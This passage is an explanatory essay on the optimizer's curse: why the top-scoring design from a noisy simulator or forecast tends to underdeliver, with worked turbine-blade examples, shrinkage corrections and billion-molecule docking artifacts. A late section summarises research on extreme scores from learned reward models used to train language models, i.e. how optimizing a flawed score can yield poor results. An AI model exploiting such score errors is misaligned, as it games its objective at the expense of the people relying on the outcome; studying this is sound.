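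If the tests have little noise, the square of r estimates the reliability of the scores, which would be about 0.16 for SIMPLER, 0.62 for REALM and 0.83 for SimFoundry.

The averages cover results that vary widely between conditions. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ρ was zero when they changed the lighting and image quality. With only five policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would reach a ρ of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. REALM's figures also probably overstate its accuracy a little, because it is the best of three simulators judged on the same real trials.

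Correlation also depends on how varied the candidates are. With the same simulator, r is 0.71 across all the turbine blade candidates but only 0.38 among the top-scoring tenth. Sato and colleagues deliberately included a policy trained from scratch to widen the range of performance. That is sensible for checking a simulator, but a team choosing between several strong designs should expect a lower correlation than it found in a mixed batch.

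DREAM's simulator underestimated real success by 7 to 14 percentage points in every case but one, where simulated and real success were equal. The size of each gap is uncertain, because with 15 trials and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is about 10 points. The perfect ranking of the three policies is also weak evidence, because a random ordering would be correct one time in six.

Even with a pessimistic simulator, a design can win partly because of its simulation error. Suppose the blade simulator underrates blades by 10 points on average, with the same spread of error as before. The top scorer of 100 blades would then score 107.7 on average and be worth 108.9. These figures are close only because the pessimism offsets the 8.9 points that selection adds to the winning score. The team would pass over better blades as often as before. If the team searched 10,000 blades, the winning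 score would be 3.6 points too high on average.

A simulator can also rank designs well when its scores are far from the real results. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) compared two policies in each of nine combinations of scene and task, with 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy. The simulator gave the better policy the higher score in eight of the nine, but its success rates were wrong by 31.4 percentage points on average. In the ninth, the policy that succeeded in 40% of real trials scored 37.5% in simulation, and the one that succeeded in 35% scored 73.75%. Choosing the higher-scoring policy would have meant a regret of only 5 points, although its score overstated its real success rate by 38.75 points. Even the regret is doubtful, because the two policies differed by only one success in 20 real trials, eight against seven.

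The researchers introduced one source of model error in that simulator when they attached each object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touched it, to stop objects from gradually slipping out. Real robots drop some objects that would stay attached in this simulator, so a policy that grips poorly could benefit from the error in every simulated run.

Checking how realistic a simulator's images look may not be an adequate substitute for real trials. Nishizawa and colleagues tried to predict from image-quality scores which simulated scenes would rank policies correctly. The best score was right in 32 of 45 cases, whereas assuming that every ranking was correct would have been right in 35.

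### Why approved projects fall short

Organizations compared forecasts with results long before they had simulators, and the results often fell short. Linder reviewed 35 capital-project studies published between 1954 and 2002 and found that over-optimism appeared to be a real problem. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, cites a 1987 survey in which 80% of finance officers at large American companies thought that project proposals overstated revenue. Of the officers who thought so, 37% believed the overstatement was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience.

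Neither explanation is necessary. As Rasmusen recounts, Brown (1974) and later Smidt (1979) noted that forecasts for adopted projects will look optimistic because companies turn down projects with low estimates. Companies never build many of the projects they underestimate, so nobody finds out how well those projects would have done.

*Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (Harrison and March, 1984) makes a similar argument about decisions in general. A postdecision surprise is the difference between what a choice delivers and what the decision maker expected, and the optimizer's curse makes it unpleasant on average. Hobbs and Hepenstal (1989) applied the idea to water resources in *Is Optimization Optimistically Biased?* A planning program in that field searches over combinations of decisions, such as how much water to allocate to each use, instead of comparing a short list of plans.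 Even when errors in the estimated benefits are unbiased, the plan it picks looks too good, because the program tends to favour the uses whose benefits the planners have overestimated.

Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, points out that estimates are also too high, on average, for projects approved because they passed a threshold, even if the projects don't compete with each other. If the turbine team accepted every blade that scored above 100, the accepted scores would be 2.8 points too high on average. A threshold of 110 would raise the average error to 6.6 points, and one of 115 to 8.8.

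Rasmusen suggests this may explain why some managers set targets that look absurdly cautious, such as requiring a forecast return of 30% in a company that actually earns less than 20%. They may believe their staff exaggerate, or they may have learned from experience which forecasts to trust. Either way, a high threshold can be a reasonable response to unbiased errors.

### Telling the curse from optimism

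A record of approved projects usually cannot show whether results fell short because forecasters were optimistic or because companies chose the projects with the most promising forecasts. In a look-back, the oil and gas industry's term for a comparison of forecasts with later results, Bratvold and colleagues (2020) found that production forecasts for Norwegian fields had been too high and their ranges too narrow. But every field in the record had passed an investment decision, so even unbiased forecasters could have produced the shortfall if companies developed the fields that looked most promising.

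Public works raise the same difficulty. According to the trade magazine ENR, researchers found that benefits fell short of forecasts by an average of 58% for bus rapid transit and 34% for rail, while forecasts for roads, bridges and power plants were fairly accurate. The samples were small for some project types. The researchers blame optimism. Ridership on a new line may also be harder to predict, in which case choosing projects by their forecast benefits would favor overestimates more strongly for transit.

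As with designs, a random sample of all the options would distinguish general optimism from the curse, because only general optimism would make the sample's forecasts too high. The number of options also helps to distinguish them, because comparing more options should increase the shortfall if the curse is the cause but not if general optimism is. Thaler describes an experiment in which selection led to overbidding without general optimism. Students bid in 48 auctions for jars that were each worth $8. Their estimates averaged $5.13, so as a group they were pessimistic, but the winning bids averaged $10.01 and the winners lost about $2 each.

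Optimism and selection can both inflate the winners' scores, and paired tests can separate their effects. If the simulator scores 20 random blades 3 points too high on average and past winners 12 points too high, optimism accounts for about 3 points of the winners' excess and selection for about 9. The random blades' average error has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so 20 tests are enough to detect optimism of that size.

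Finding a random sample of past projects is harder, because organizations rarely build what they reject. Pohl describes World Bank rates of return for more than 1,000 projects, estimated at appraisal and again when construction was complete. This record contains only projects that went ahead, and the later estimates are still partly forecasts. A better comparison group might be projects that an organization had to carry out whatever their forecast return, for example to meet a new safety rule. If their forecasts were accurate while those of freely chosen projects were too high, selection would be the more likely cause of the overestimates.

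Organizations may consider more options when a project is unfamiliar, and forecasts for unfamiliar projects tend to have larger errors. The shortfall could therefore grow with the number of options partly because the forecasts were worse. Comparing projects of the same type, with forecasts made by the same method, reduces this problem.

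## Correcting the winner's score by shrinkage

A team that knows roughly how much true performance and simulator error vary can correct its scores before it chooses. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian way to do this in *The Optimizer's Curse* and called it "disciplined skepticism". It has four steps:

1. The team states a prior, a probability distribution for the candidates' true performance based on what it knew before it ran the simulator.
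2. It states how accurate the scores are, as the distribution of scores that a design of given true performance could receive.
3. It combines the two by Bayes' rule. The result is a posterior distribution for each design's true performance, and the mean of that distribution is the posterior mean.
4. It chooses the design with the highest posterior mean and reports that mean instead of the score.

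If true performance and simulator error are both normal and the errors are independent, then

posterior mean = prior mean + reliability × (score − prior mean)

where the reliability is t²/(t² + s²), as before. This is shrinkage, since it moves every score towards the average. In the turbine example, with a mean of 100 and t = s = 5, the team corrects the best of 100 blades from its average score of 117.7 to 108.9. The posterior standard deviation is 3.5 points, so the team can also report a 95% range of about 102 to 116.

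### Why the expected disappointment is zero

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the proof in a few lines. Once the team has its scores, its choice and the posterior mean it reports are both fixed. If the prior and the error model are right, the chosen design's true performance, averaged over all the cases that produce these scores, equals that posterior mean. The average disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of scores, and so zero overall.

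Picking the design with the highest corrected value does not bring the curse back, because the corrected values are posterior means, which are right on average for any given set of scores, and the team chooses using only those scores. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the curse should return because the corrected values are just new estimates. It would return if they were unbiased only in the way raw scores are, which is on average for a given true performance.

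The same reasoning shows that the method picks better designs. The average true performance of the chosen design equals the average of its posterior mean, whatever rule the team uses to choose it. Always choosing the design with the highest posterior mean maximizes that average, so no other rule based on the same scores can do better on average.

These averages run over many sets of designs drawn from the prior. For any one set, the correction can be too strong or too weak. In the earlier example with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, suppose the team knows the mean and standard deviation of those values. With Δ = 1, the corrected figures from Smith and Winkler imply an average top score of 1.22 for a design worth 0.68, and shrinkage lowers the score to 0.61. With Δ = 2, the top score averages 2.05, the design is worth 1.84 and the corrected score is 1.64, so shrinkage replaces an overstatement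 of 0.21 with an understatement of 0.20. On a short list with a clear winner, the correction may not be worth making.

### When some scores are more reliable than others

Suppose the turbine team has two leading blades. The first scores 118, with the usual error spread of 5. The second is a more conventional blade that the simulator predicts better, with an error spread of 2.5, and it scores 114. Both come from the same population, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. The reliabilities are 0.5 and 25/(25 + 6.25) = 0.8, so the posterior means are

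first blade: 100 + 0.5 × 18 = 109

second blade: 100 + 0.8 × 14 = 111.2

The team should build the second blade, although its score is 4 points lower, because there is about a 70% chance that it is actually better. The first blade would have needed a score above 122.4 to be the better choice.

The answer depends on which designs count as comparable. If the first blade belonged to a new family whose members average 112 with the same spread, its score of 118 would shrink only to 115, and it would be the better choice again. A team can undo the correction by inventing a favorable family for its preferred design, so the groups should be defined before anyone sees the scores.

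### Estimating the prior from the candidates

Ben-Haim raises the obvious practical objection, which is that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. If there are many candidates, their own scores can supply much of the prior. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. The average score estimates the prior mean. The variance of the scores estimates t² + s², so subtracting the error variance leaves an estimate of t². (If the errors have different spreads, the team subtracts their average variance, then computes a separate reliability for each design.)

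The scores of 100 turbine blades have a variance of about 50. Tests have shown that the error has a standard deviation of 5, so the team subtracts an error variance of 25. This leaves 25 for true performance, which gives a reliability of one half. The 95% range for the variance, 38 to 67, corresponds to reliabilities of 0.35 to 0.63 and puts the corrected top score between 106 and 111. With ten blades, the same calculation could produce any reliability from 0 to 0.85, so a team with that few designs needs a prior from earlier projects.

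We can apply shrinkage to the gold-coin puzzle from the comments on Muehlhauser's post. The nine unreliable labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, with a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. Each label's error is the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, which has a variance of 66.5, so only 5 is left for real differences between the boxes. The reliability is therefore 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4. That is just below the 50 coins in the box with the exact label, so the correction leads to the right choice. The box labeled 60 actually holds 45 coins, and the corrected estimate is still too high because the nine labels were a little high on average.

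A slightly different formula reverses the choice. The James–Stein estimator, a classical result of the 1960s, shrinks K values towards their mean by using

reliability = 1 − (K − 3) · s² / S

where S is the sum of their squared distances from the mean. For the nine boxes this gives 0.30 instead of 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks only to 52. With 100 candidates, the two formulas hardly differ. With nine, the data cannot settle a close decision. The attraction of James–Stein is that for normal errors of equal spread and at least four candidates, it lowers the total squared error on average whatever the true values are. But that guarantee covers all the candidates together and not the winner alone. Berman and colleagues warn that shrinking towards the overall average can underrate an option that really is far better than the rest.

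A hierarchical model combines outside knowledge with the scores. In Smith and Winkler's version, the average of the current designs is unknown and has its own prior, so scores shrink towards a weighted average of the team's expectation and the batch average. Suppose the team expects a new blade family to average 100, give or take 5, and its scores average 104. The scores should shrink towards 103.9 if there are 100 blades and towards 102.9 if there are only five.

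In a 2007 paper, Gelman, Rogard and Lu independently arrived at methods similar to Smith and Winkler's. Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while the 2007 paper studied decision trees with many separate choices between two options. It compared hierarchical Bayes with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new estimates from a fitted model to see how much the choice inflates the total. In the 2026 post *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman thinks Smith and Winkler made a much better case for the importance of the problem, and notes that the 2007 paper had only three citations.

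The many-choices case deserves more attention in engineering because small overstatements add up. Suppose a machine has 20 components, with two equally good options for each, and the simulator scores every option with an independent error of standard deviation 1. Picking the higher-scoring option for each component adds 0.56 to the overstatement on average, so the simulator overrates the finished machine by an average of 11.3. The error for a machine fixed in advance would have a standard deviation of only 4.5.

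### Errors that designs have in common

Shared errors can make an empirical Bayes correction much too large. In the earlier case where the blade errors have a correlation of 0.75, only 6.25 of their variance of 25 differs between blades, and the scores have a variance of about 31 instead of 50. A team that subtracts the full 25 is left with 6.25 for the variance of true performance, and concludes that the reliability is 0.2. It would correct the top score of 100 blades from 114.0 to 102.8, although that blade's true performance is 111.2 on average. Subtracting only 6.25 gives the correct reliability of 0.8.

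Shrinking towards the batch average doesn't remove the shared error, because that error raises the average too. If the team is confident that such blades average 100 and this batch of 100 blades averages 104, almost all of the extra 4 points is probably shared error, and the team can subtract it from every score. But if the blades might really be better than usual, the team should leave most of the 4 points in, as the hierarchical model does. The team can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone, so it has to rely on outside knowledge or test some blades.

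### Why the number of candidates drops out

The formula for the posterior mean does not include the number of candidates, so a blade that scores 117.7 shrinks to 108.9 whether it was the best of 100 or the only one simulated. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this in 1994. A Bayesian posterior takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst picked the design in advance or because it won. Yet the overstatement in the winner's score grows with the number of candidates.

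The two facts are consistent because the correction is proportional to the lead. The best of 100 blades has a larger lead over the average than the best of ten, so it loses more points. A blade simulated alone would reach 117.7 only about once in 160 tries, but when it did, error would have contributed as much to its score as to the winner's.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, checked this by simulation. The true values had a variance of 1 and the errors had a variance of 4, so the reliability was 0.2. Senn simulated treatments in batches of ten and kept the true and observed values of one treatment from each batch. Senn picked the treatment at random in 500 batches and took the one with the highest observed value in another 500. The slope of true value on observed value was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners.

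All this assumes that the prior is right. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), many Bayesian analyses give nearly the same answers as ordinary analyses that ignore selection, which everyone agrees are invalid when selection has occurred. This happens with very wide priors, which analysts often use to express ignorance. If the turbine team set t = 50, the reliability would be 0.99 and the top score would shrink only to 117.5. That prior is not neutral, because it implies that blades differ enormously and that the best of 100 should score about 226. The actual scores have a standard deviation of 7, which would rule it out.

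Senn traces the puzzle to the assumption that the prior is fully known. The other 99 blades then carry no information about the winner, because the team already knows the population they came from. If the team is unsure of the population, the number of other blades and their average score do matter. In Senn's example, a drug compound scores 3, the error variance is 0.5, and the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On its own, the compound has a posterior mean of 2. The estimate changes if the compound is one of 100 related compounds and the others average 1. By Senn's formula, the posterior mean falls to 1.34 if differences between related compounds account for only a tenth of the prior variance, since the compound's lead over the others is then mostly error. It rises to 2.21 if those differences account for four fifths. The scores are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know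 how much related compounds usually differ.

The team also has to use all its results. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, distinguish two cases for a company that runs online experiments. If it tests many different changes and launches those that pass a threshold, a good prior is enough to correct the estimates. If it tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the experiments that pass, it must also adjust for selection. The second case arises in simulation when someone runs one blade with ten random seeds and records only the best score. If the random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, that score is about 4.6 points too high on average. Ordinary shrinkage does not correct for this bias, but averaging all ten runs avoids it.

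### What a wrong prior does to the turbine result

The table shows how the team would correct the average top score of 117.7 under various mistaken assumptions. The blade's true performance still averages 108.9.

| Assumption | Reliability used | Corrected score | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.50 | 108.9 | none |
| True performance varies twice as much (t = 10) | 0.80 | 114.2 | 5.3 too high |
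| True performance varies half as much (t = 2.5) | 0.20 | 103.5 | 5.3 too low |
| Only the random part of the error counts (s = 3) | 0.74 | 113.0 | 4.2 too high |
| Prior mean is 105 | 0.50 | 111.4 | 2.5 too high |
| No correction | 1.00 | 117.7 | 8.9 too high |

Re-runs measure only the random part, so it is easy to mistakenly count only that part. This leaves nearly half of the overstatement in place.

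A poor correction can be worse than none, although it still helps in this example. If the simulator's error spread were 2.5, the best of 100 blades would score 114.0 and have a true performance of 111.2. A team that still assumed a spread of 5 would correct the score to 107.0, which is further from the true performance than the raw score is.

These mistakes affect only the forecast when all the scores are equally reliable, but they can also change the choice when reliabilities differ. The conventional blade that scored 114 has a higher corrected score than the blade that scored 118 as long as t is less than 7.7. Judging from the 100 scores, t is between about 3.7 and 6.5, so the team can be fairly confident in choosing the conventional blade.

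The normal model is also an assumption, and it fails badly if the top-ranked designs are rare ones that exploit a specific flaw in the simulator.

### Tests against repeated experiments

Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage on 167 online experiments that Meta had run twice. Uncorrected estimates missed by 1.280 thousandths on average. Shrinking them all by the ordinary normal formula cut this error by 12%, to 1.121. Their own hybrid method cut it by 21%, to 1.012. If the comparison was with the second run's estimates, noise in those estimates would make every method look less accurate than it is. Shrinkage made no clear difference to the 90% intervals, whose coverage was 91% or 92% with every method.

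Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the hybrid method's correction approaches zero as an estimate becomes more extreme, so very strong effects survive. The ordinary correction keeps growing. Applied to the turbine blades, the hybrid formula would never subtract more than about 4.5 points. It would correct 117.7 to 113.7, which is 4.8 too high if true performance is normally distributed. The method suits a field where an extreme estimate usually reflects a real breakthrough. In a design search, an extreme score may well come from a fault in the simulator, and the hybrid method would then barely correct the scores that most need correcting.

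In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) obtained a less encouraging result with data on American neighborhoods, ranked by how well children from poorer families who grow up there do as adults. They simulated picking the best-looking neighborhoods in each of the 50 largest commuting zones. Empirical Bayes with a normal prior reduced the overstatement but did not remove it. Its intervals covered the true value from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the zone, and on average they did worse where the normal distribution was a poorer fit. This poor coverage matters more to a team that uses shrinkage to set a guaranteed minimum performance than to one that only needs a reasonable central estimate.

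### Corrections that need no prior

Andrews and colleagues developed corrections that work whatever the designs' true performance, provided the errors are normal and their spread is known. Because the winner must have scored above the runner-up, its score, given its true performance, follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. One of the corrections, the conditional correction, finds the true performance for which the observed score would be the median of this cut-off distribution. The resulting estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever design wins.

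For a blade that scores 117.7 with an error spread of 5, the estimate depends heavily on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score | Conditional estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 110.0 | 117.2 |
| 115.2 | 112.3 |
| 117.2 | 83.5 |

A score of 115.2 is typical for the second best of 100 blades. The normal prior gives 108.9 in all three cases. When the two leaders are nearly tied, the conditional estimate can fall absurdly low, because a score just above the cut-off is weak evidence that the true value is low and gives little indication of how low. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid in most cases. It computes a wide interval that allows for all the candidates at once, then applies the conditional correction within it. With 100 blades and their usual settings, the hybrid estimate could not fall below about 97.

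In their neighborhood data, the stronger guarantee came with a much wider interval. The uncorrected estimates implied that the selected neighborhoods raise a child's adult income by 12.25 percentile points compared with the average neighborhood where families with housing vouchers lived. The hybrid estimate was 10.27, with an average interval width of 3.58 points. The conditional estimate was 8.19, with an average width of 21.46.

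The same researchers re-examined JOBSTART, a trial of job training for school dropouts at 13 American sites. Only the San Jose site did well, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government copied its program at 12 other sites, earnings fell by an estimated $1,135, a change within the margin of error. In simulations based on the trial, the estimated effect at the best-looking site was too high by nearly $2,000. Yet the conditional and hybrid corrections changed the actual San Jose estimate by at most $3, because it was so far ahead of the others. Andrews and colleagues concluded that selection alone could not explain the failure to replicate.

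Shrinkage with a normal prior could have given a very different figure. Their calculations imply that real differences between sites accounted for only a little over a quarter of the variance in the estimates, so the San Jose site would lose nearly three quarters of its lead over the average site. A normal prior treats an isolated success as mostly luck, while the conditional correction treats it as a clear winner. The San Jose program had also done well in a separate trial, which suggests that much of its lead was real and that a normal prior would have shrunk its estimate too much.

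Ben-Haim suggests choosing without a prior, by picking the design that could tolerate the largest error and still meet a requirement. This robustness is the score's margin above the requirement divided by the error spread. For the blades scoring 118 and 114, the rule favors the second if the requirement is below 110 and the first if it is above. At a requirement of 112, the first blade has a margin of 1.2 error spreads and the second only 0.8. But if the turbine prior is right, the first blade has a 20% chance of reaching 112 and the second a 36% chance, because the robustness rule doesn't correct the score of 118 for likely overestimation. The rule also produces no forecast, so the team would still have to decide what performance to promise.

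### Matching the correction to the decision

The truly best of 100 blades performs at 112.5 on average, while the best-scoring one performs at 108.9. The team should subtract 8.9 points from the chosen blade's score of 117.7 to predict how that blade will perform, but only 5.2 to estimate the best performance available in the batch. Neither subtraction reduces the regret, which is the average gap of 3.6 points between the two blades.

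Berman and colleagues compared corrections for these goals in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, measuring the gap between treatments in standard deviations of individual outcomes. One correction was cross-fitting, which splits the data in half, chooses with one half and evaluates with the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Another was the bootstrap, which repeats the choice on resampled data to estimate the bias.

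| Goal | No gap | Gap of 0.2 to 0.5 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the winner's performance without bias | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| Estimate the true best's performance without bias | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Minimize regret | Any method | No correction | No correction |

Removing bias tends to make an estimate more variable, so the ranking of the methods changes if the goal is a small squared error. Bayesian shrinkage did best on this measure when the treatments were equal. It also did well in simulations modelled on a commercial testing platform where 82% of the variations had no effect, particularly in simulations with few variations.

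Splitting the data raises regret because the team chooses with less evidence. For two blades that differ by 5 points, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average regret is 1.2 points. If the team used only half of its data to choose and the error variance doubled, the average regret would be 1.5 points. Splitting also doesn't remove the part of a simulator's error that comes from its model.

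The advice to make no correction when minimizing regret applies when the options' scores are equally reliable. Berman and colleagues gave every treatment about the same number of participants, so shrinking the averages would nearly always have left the same winner. With the blades that scored 118 and 114, choosing by raw score instead of shrunken score gives a blade worth 2.2 points less on average.

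## Choosing from the top of a very large ranking

Shrinkage with a normal prior treats a very high score as part real quality and part ordinary error. In a very large search, a few designs can have errors far larger than the rest, and those designs collect at the top of the ranking. The best evidence of this comes from drug discovery, where researchers have scored billions of candidates and tested hundreds of them in the laboratory.

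### Billions of molecules and a few hundred tests

Many drugs work by binding to a protein. Docking software takes a three-dimensional model of the protein, tries a molecule in many positions and shapes inside one of the protein's pockets, and scores the best fit. Here the candidate designs are molecules, and true performance is how strongly a molecule binds. Suppliers now list billions of molecules that nobody has made but that they can make to order. A team can dock a billion of them but can usually afford to make and test at most a few hundred.

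In 2023 Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, measured how the best scores change as a library grows. The group docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, the dopamine D4, σ2 and serotonin 5HT2A receptors. It drew random subsets of each library, from 100,000 molecules up to a billion where the library was large enough, and examined the 5,000 best scores in each subset. These scores improved by roughly the same amount each time the subset grew tenfold, with no sign of levelling off, and the very best scores improved faster.

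If scores were normally distributed, by contrast, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates would add less to the average top score. Going from 100,000 to a million would add 0.48 standard deviations, and going from 100 million to a billion would add only 0.38. A top score that rises by more with each tenfold increase is therefore a warning sign, and a team can check for it without building anything.

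The molecules with these scores were rare artifacts, designs that score extremely well because of a specific flaw in the simulator rather than an unusually good fit to their proteins. For the D4 receptor, the software had bent molecules into shapes that would take too much energy to hold. For the σ2 receptor, it had underestimated the energy needed to strip water from some molecules, and had given others the wrong electric charges or the wrong tautomer, a chemical form with a hydrogen atom in a different place. When the group docked 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor, more than 98% of the top 100 were the wrong tautomer. Artifacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000, whereas molecules with ordinary errors occur throughout the ranking.

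A team can repair a flaw after finding it. According to *Filtering and Hit Picking*, a guide to the docking software, users now normally set a limit on strain in advance, so that the program never docks badly bent shapes. But the next protein may expose a different flaw, and tests before the search will probably miss it. One of the group's control tests for the 5HT2A receptor checked whether the software ranked 47 known binders above 2,050 similar molecules that were unlikely to bind. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact, a random set of 2,050 has only a 2% chance of containing one. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 molecules.

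### Picking across rank ranges

Shoichet's group used simple arithmetic to show how artifacts come to fill the top of a ranking as the library grows. Suppose that one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact, and that artifacts outrank everything else. A library of a million molecules contains 10 of them, which take a tenth of the places in the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to fill the top 100 a hundred times over. The software is no worse, but the top 100 is now the highest-ranked one in 10 million molecules instead of one in 10,000.

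The group's remedy is to pick molecules from several ranges of the ranking. In its simulation, a team that could test 100 molecules took 20 from each of five ranges: ranks 1–100, 101–1,000, 1,001–10,000, 10,001–100,000 and 100,001–1,000,000. For the larger libraries, this reduced the share of artifacts among the picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%. The simulated artifacts had a range of scores. If 10,000 artifacts instead held the first 10,000 places, they would fill three of the five ranges and make up 60% of the picks. The team would still have 40 useful tests, compared with none if it tested only the top 100.

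Choosing molecules from lower in the ranking does little harm if they are about as likely to bind as those at the top. In earlier tests on the D4 and σ2 receptors, the chance of binding leveled off above a certain score, and a large library can have hundreds of thousands of molecules above that point.

Picking across score ranges sacrifices more performance if quality keeps rising with score. Suppose the turbine team could score a billion blades, with the usual spread of 5 points in both true performance and error, and no artifacts. The 100 top-scoring blades would have an average true performance of 119.0, compared with 115.5 for 100 blades picked across the five ranges. If the team tested all 100 and kept the best, it would lose only about 2 points, because a fifth of its picks would still come from the very top. Shoichet's group points out that picking across ranges also does nothing about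 ordinary errors.

### Larger libraries still produce better drugs

Most laboratory results favor libraries larger than a few million molecules, despite the artifacts. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares two searches for molecules that block AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria resist penicillin-like antibiotics. Researchers docked 99 million molecules and tested 44 in the earlier search, then docked 1.7 billion and tested 1,521 in the later one. The later search had twice the hit rate, the share of tested molecules that worked, and its inhibitors were more potent. It also produced fifty times as many inhibitors, but mostly because the researchers tested about 35 times as many molecules. When they drew smaller samples from the 1,521, the hit rate became stable only with several hundred molecules, so the hit rate from the earlier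 44 tests is a very rough baseline.

*Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes*, which reports those 44 tests, also describes 549 tests against the D4 receptor, using molecules from a library of 138 million. Hit rates fell almost steadily as docking scores got worse.

In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) extended the AmpC search to 13.2 billion molecules. They compared 187 of the molecules they had tested from this library with the 187 top-scoring molecules tested from the 1.7 billion. By the same standard of potency, 27 from the larger library and 11 from the smaller one were strong inhibitors. The most potent was nearly four times as strong as the best of the 187 from the smaller library. The 1.7-billion search had produced a better inhibitor than that, but it ranked 391st by score among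 the molecules tested.

Mailhot and colleagues also give overall hit rates of 2%, 25% and 37% for the three AmpC libraries. The 2% rate does not fit the twofold improvement reported earlier, and would mean a single hit in 44 tests. The comparison of two equal groups is more informative.

The benefit was less clear for the cannabinoid CB2 receptor. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026) found a hit rate of 17% with both a library of 7 million molecules and one of 2.6 billion. The larger library did better among high-scoring molecules, and its best hits were 4 to 14 times as potent. But the team tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, so that library's true hit rate could plausibly be from 7% to 35%. The team also used a different receptor structure for each library.

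Larger libraries can help even as their highest-scoring molecules get worse, because these teams did not simply take the highest scores. According to Mailhot and colleagues, hit rates in earlier searches were highest at a cut-off of about the best one in 100,000, and artifacts began to appear beyond the best one in a million. In a library of 13.2 billion, the best one in a million is 13,200 molecules, so a team that tested the top few hundred would choose only from the range where artifacts appear. But nearly 120,000 molecules lie between the two cut-offs, compared with about nine in a library of a million.

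Mailhot and colleagues kept about the top one in 250,000 molecules, which left 50,165. They removed those with poorly matched hydrogen bonds, grouped similar molecules, inspected the remaining candidates by eye and had 241 made. They also considered only negatively charged molecules, because AmpC binds almost nothing else. In the 1.7-billion search, most of the few top-scoring molecules without a negative charge had been artifacts. The charge filter works because it uses knowledge of the enzyme instead of the docking score.

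### When a higher score means a worse design

Whether more search keeps helping depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Normal errors have light tails, and if they are independent of true performance, a higher score always means higher expected true performance. The same is true of any independent error with a log-concave density, one whose logarithm never curves upwards.

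In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results about extreme scores. They studied the learned scores that developers use to train language models, but the results apply to any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. Both results describe the candidates that score above a threshold as that threshold keeps rising.

- Suppose that the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential curve, and that true values have a finite average but no upper limit. The average true value of the remaining candidates then grows without limit.
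- Suppose instead that the error has a heavy tail and that the tail of the true values is sufficiently lighter. The average true value of the remaining candidates then falls back to the average of all candidates.

The second result requires errors to be subexponential, meaning that when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous. Similarly, an extreme score could come from an exceptional design or an exceptional error, and if exceptional errors are much more common, they cause nearly all extreme scores. Since the errors are independent of quality, the designs with those scores are only average.

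Both results describe a limit, so a team cannot use them to find the score at which the problem begins. Real errors may also depend on quality, in which case neither result strictly applies. Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of two learned scores by sampling tens of thousands of random texts, and most of the samples looked light-tailed. Because random samples seldom reach the extremes, they also searched for texts with very high scores and found nothing dramatic. A design team could run the same two checks on its simulator.

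A small group of very large docking errors can have much the same effect as heavy-tailed errors over the range of scores that a search reaches. Docking errors are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because no docking program can produce an infinite score. Suppose that one turbine blade in 100,000 has a feature that triggers a fault in the simulator, and that these blades are otherwise typical. The table shows the average true performance of the top-scoring blade without the fault, with a fault that always adds 40 points, and with a fault that adds an average of 40 points with a standard deviation of 20.

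| Blades scored | Expected number of artifacts | No fault | Fault always adds 40 | Fault adds 40 on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 108.9 | 108.9 | 108.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 113.6 | 112.4 | 112.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 117.2 | 105.3 | 101.8 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 | 121.5 | 113.6 | 104.5 |

The fault makes little difference among 10,000 blades, because a batch that size usually contains no artifacts. Among a million blades there are about ten, and one of them nearly always gets the top score. If the fault always adds 40 points, the top blade scores 151 on average, but its true performance is only 105, which is less than that of the best of 100 blades.

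With a billion blades, the fixed fault does less damage. The search includes 10,000 blades whose scores the fault raises by the same 40 points, so true performance helps decide which of them wins. The winner is as good as the best blade the team would find by searching 10,000 with a simulator that lacked the fault. When the size of the fault varies, the winner is mostly the blade with the largest error, and its true performance stays much closer to the average of 100. With heavy-tailed errors, the winner's true performance would eventually fall back to 100 as the search grew.

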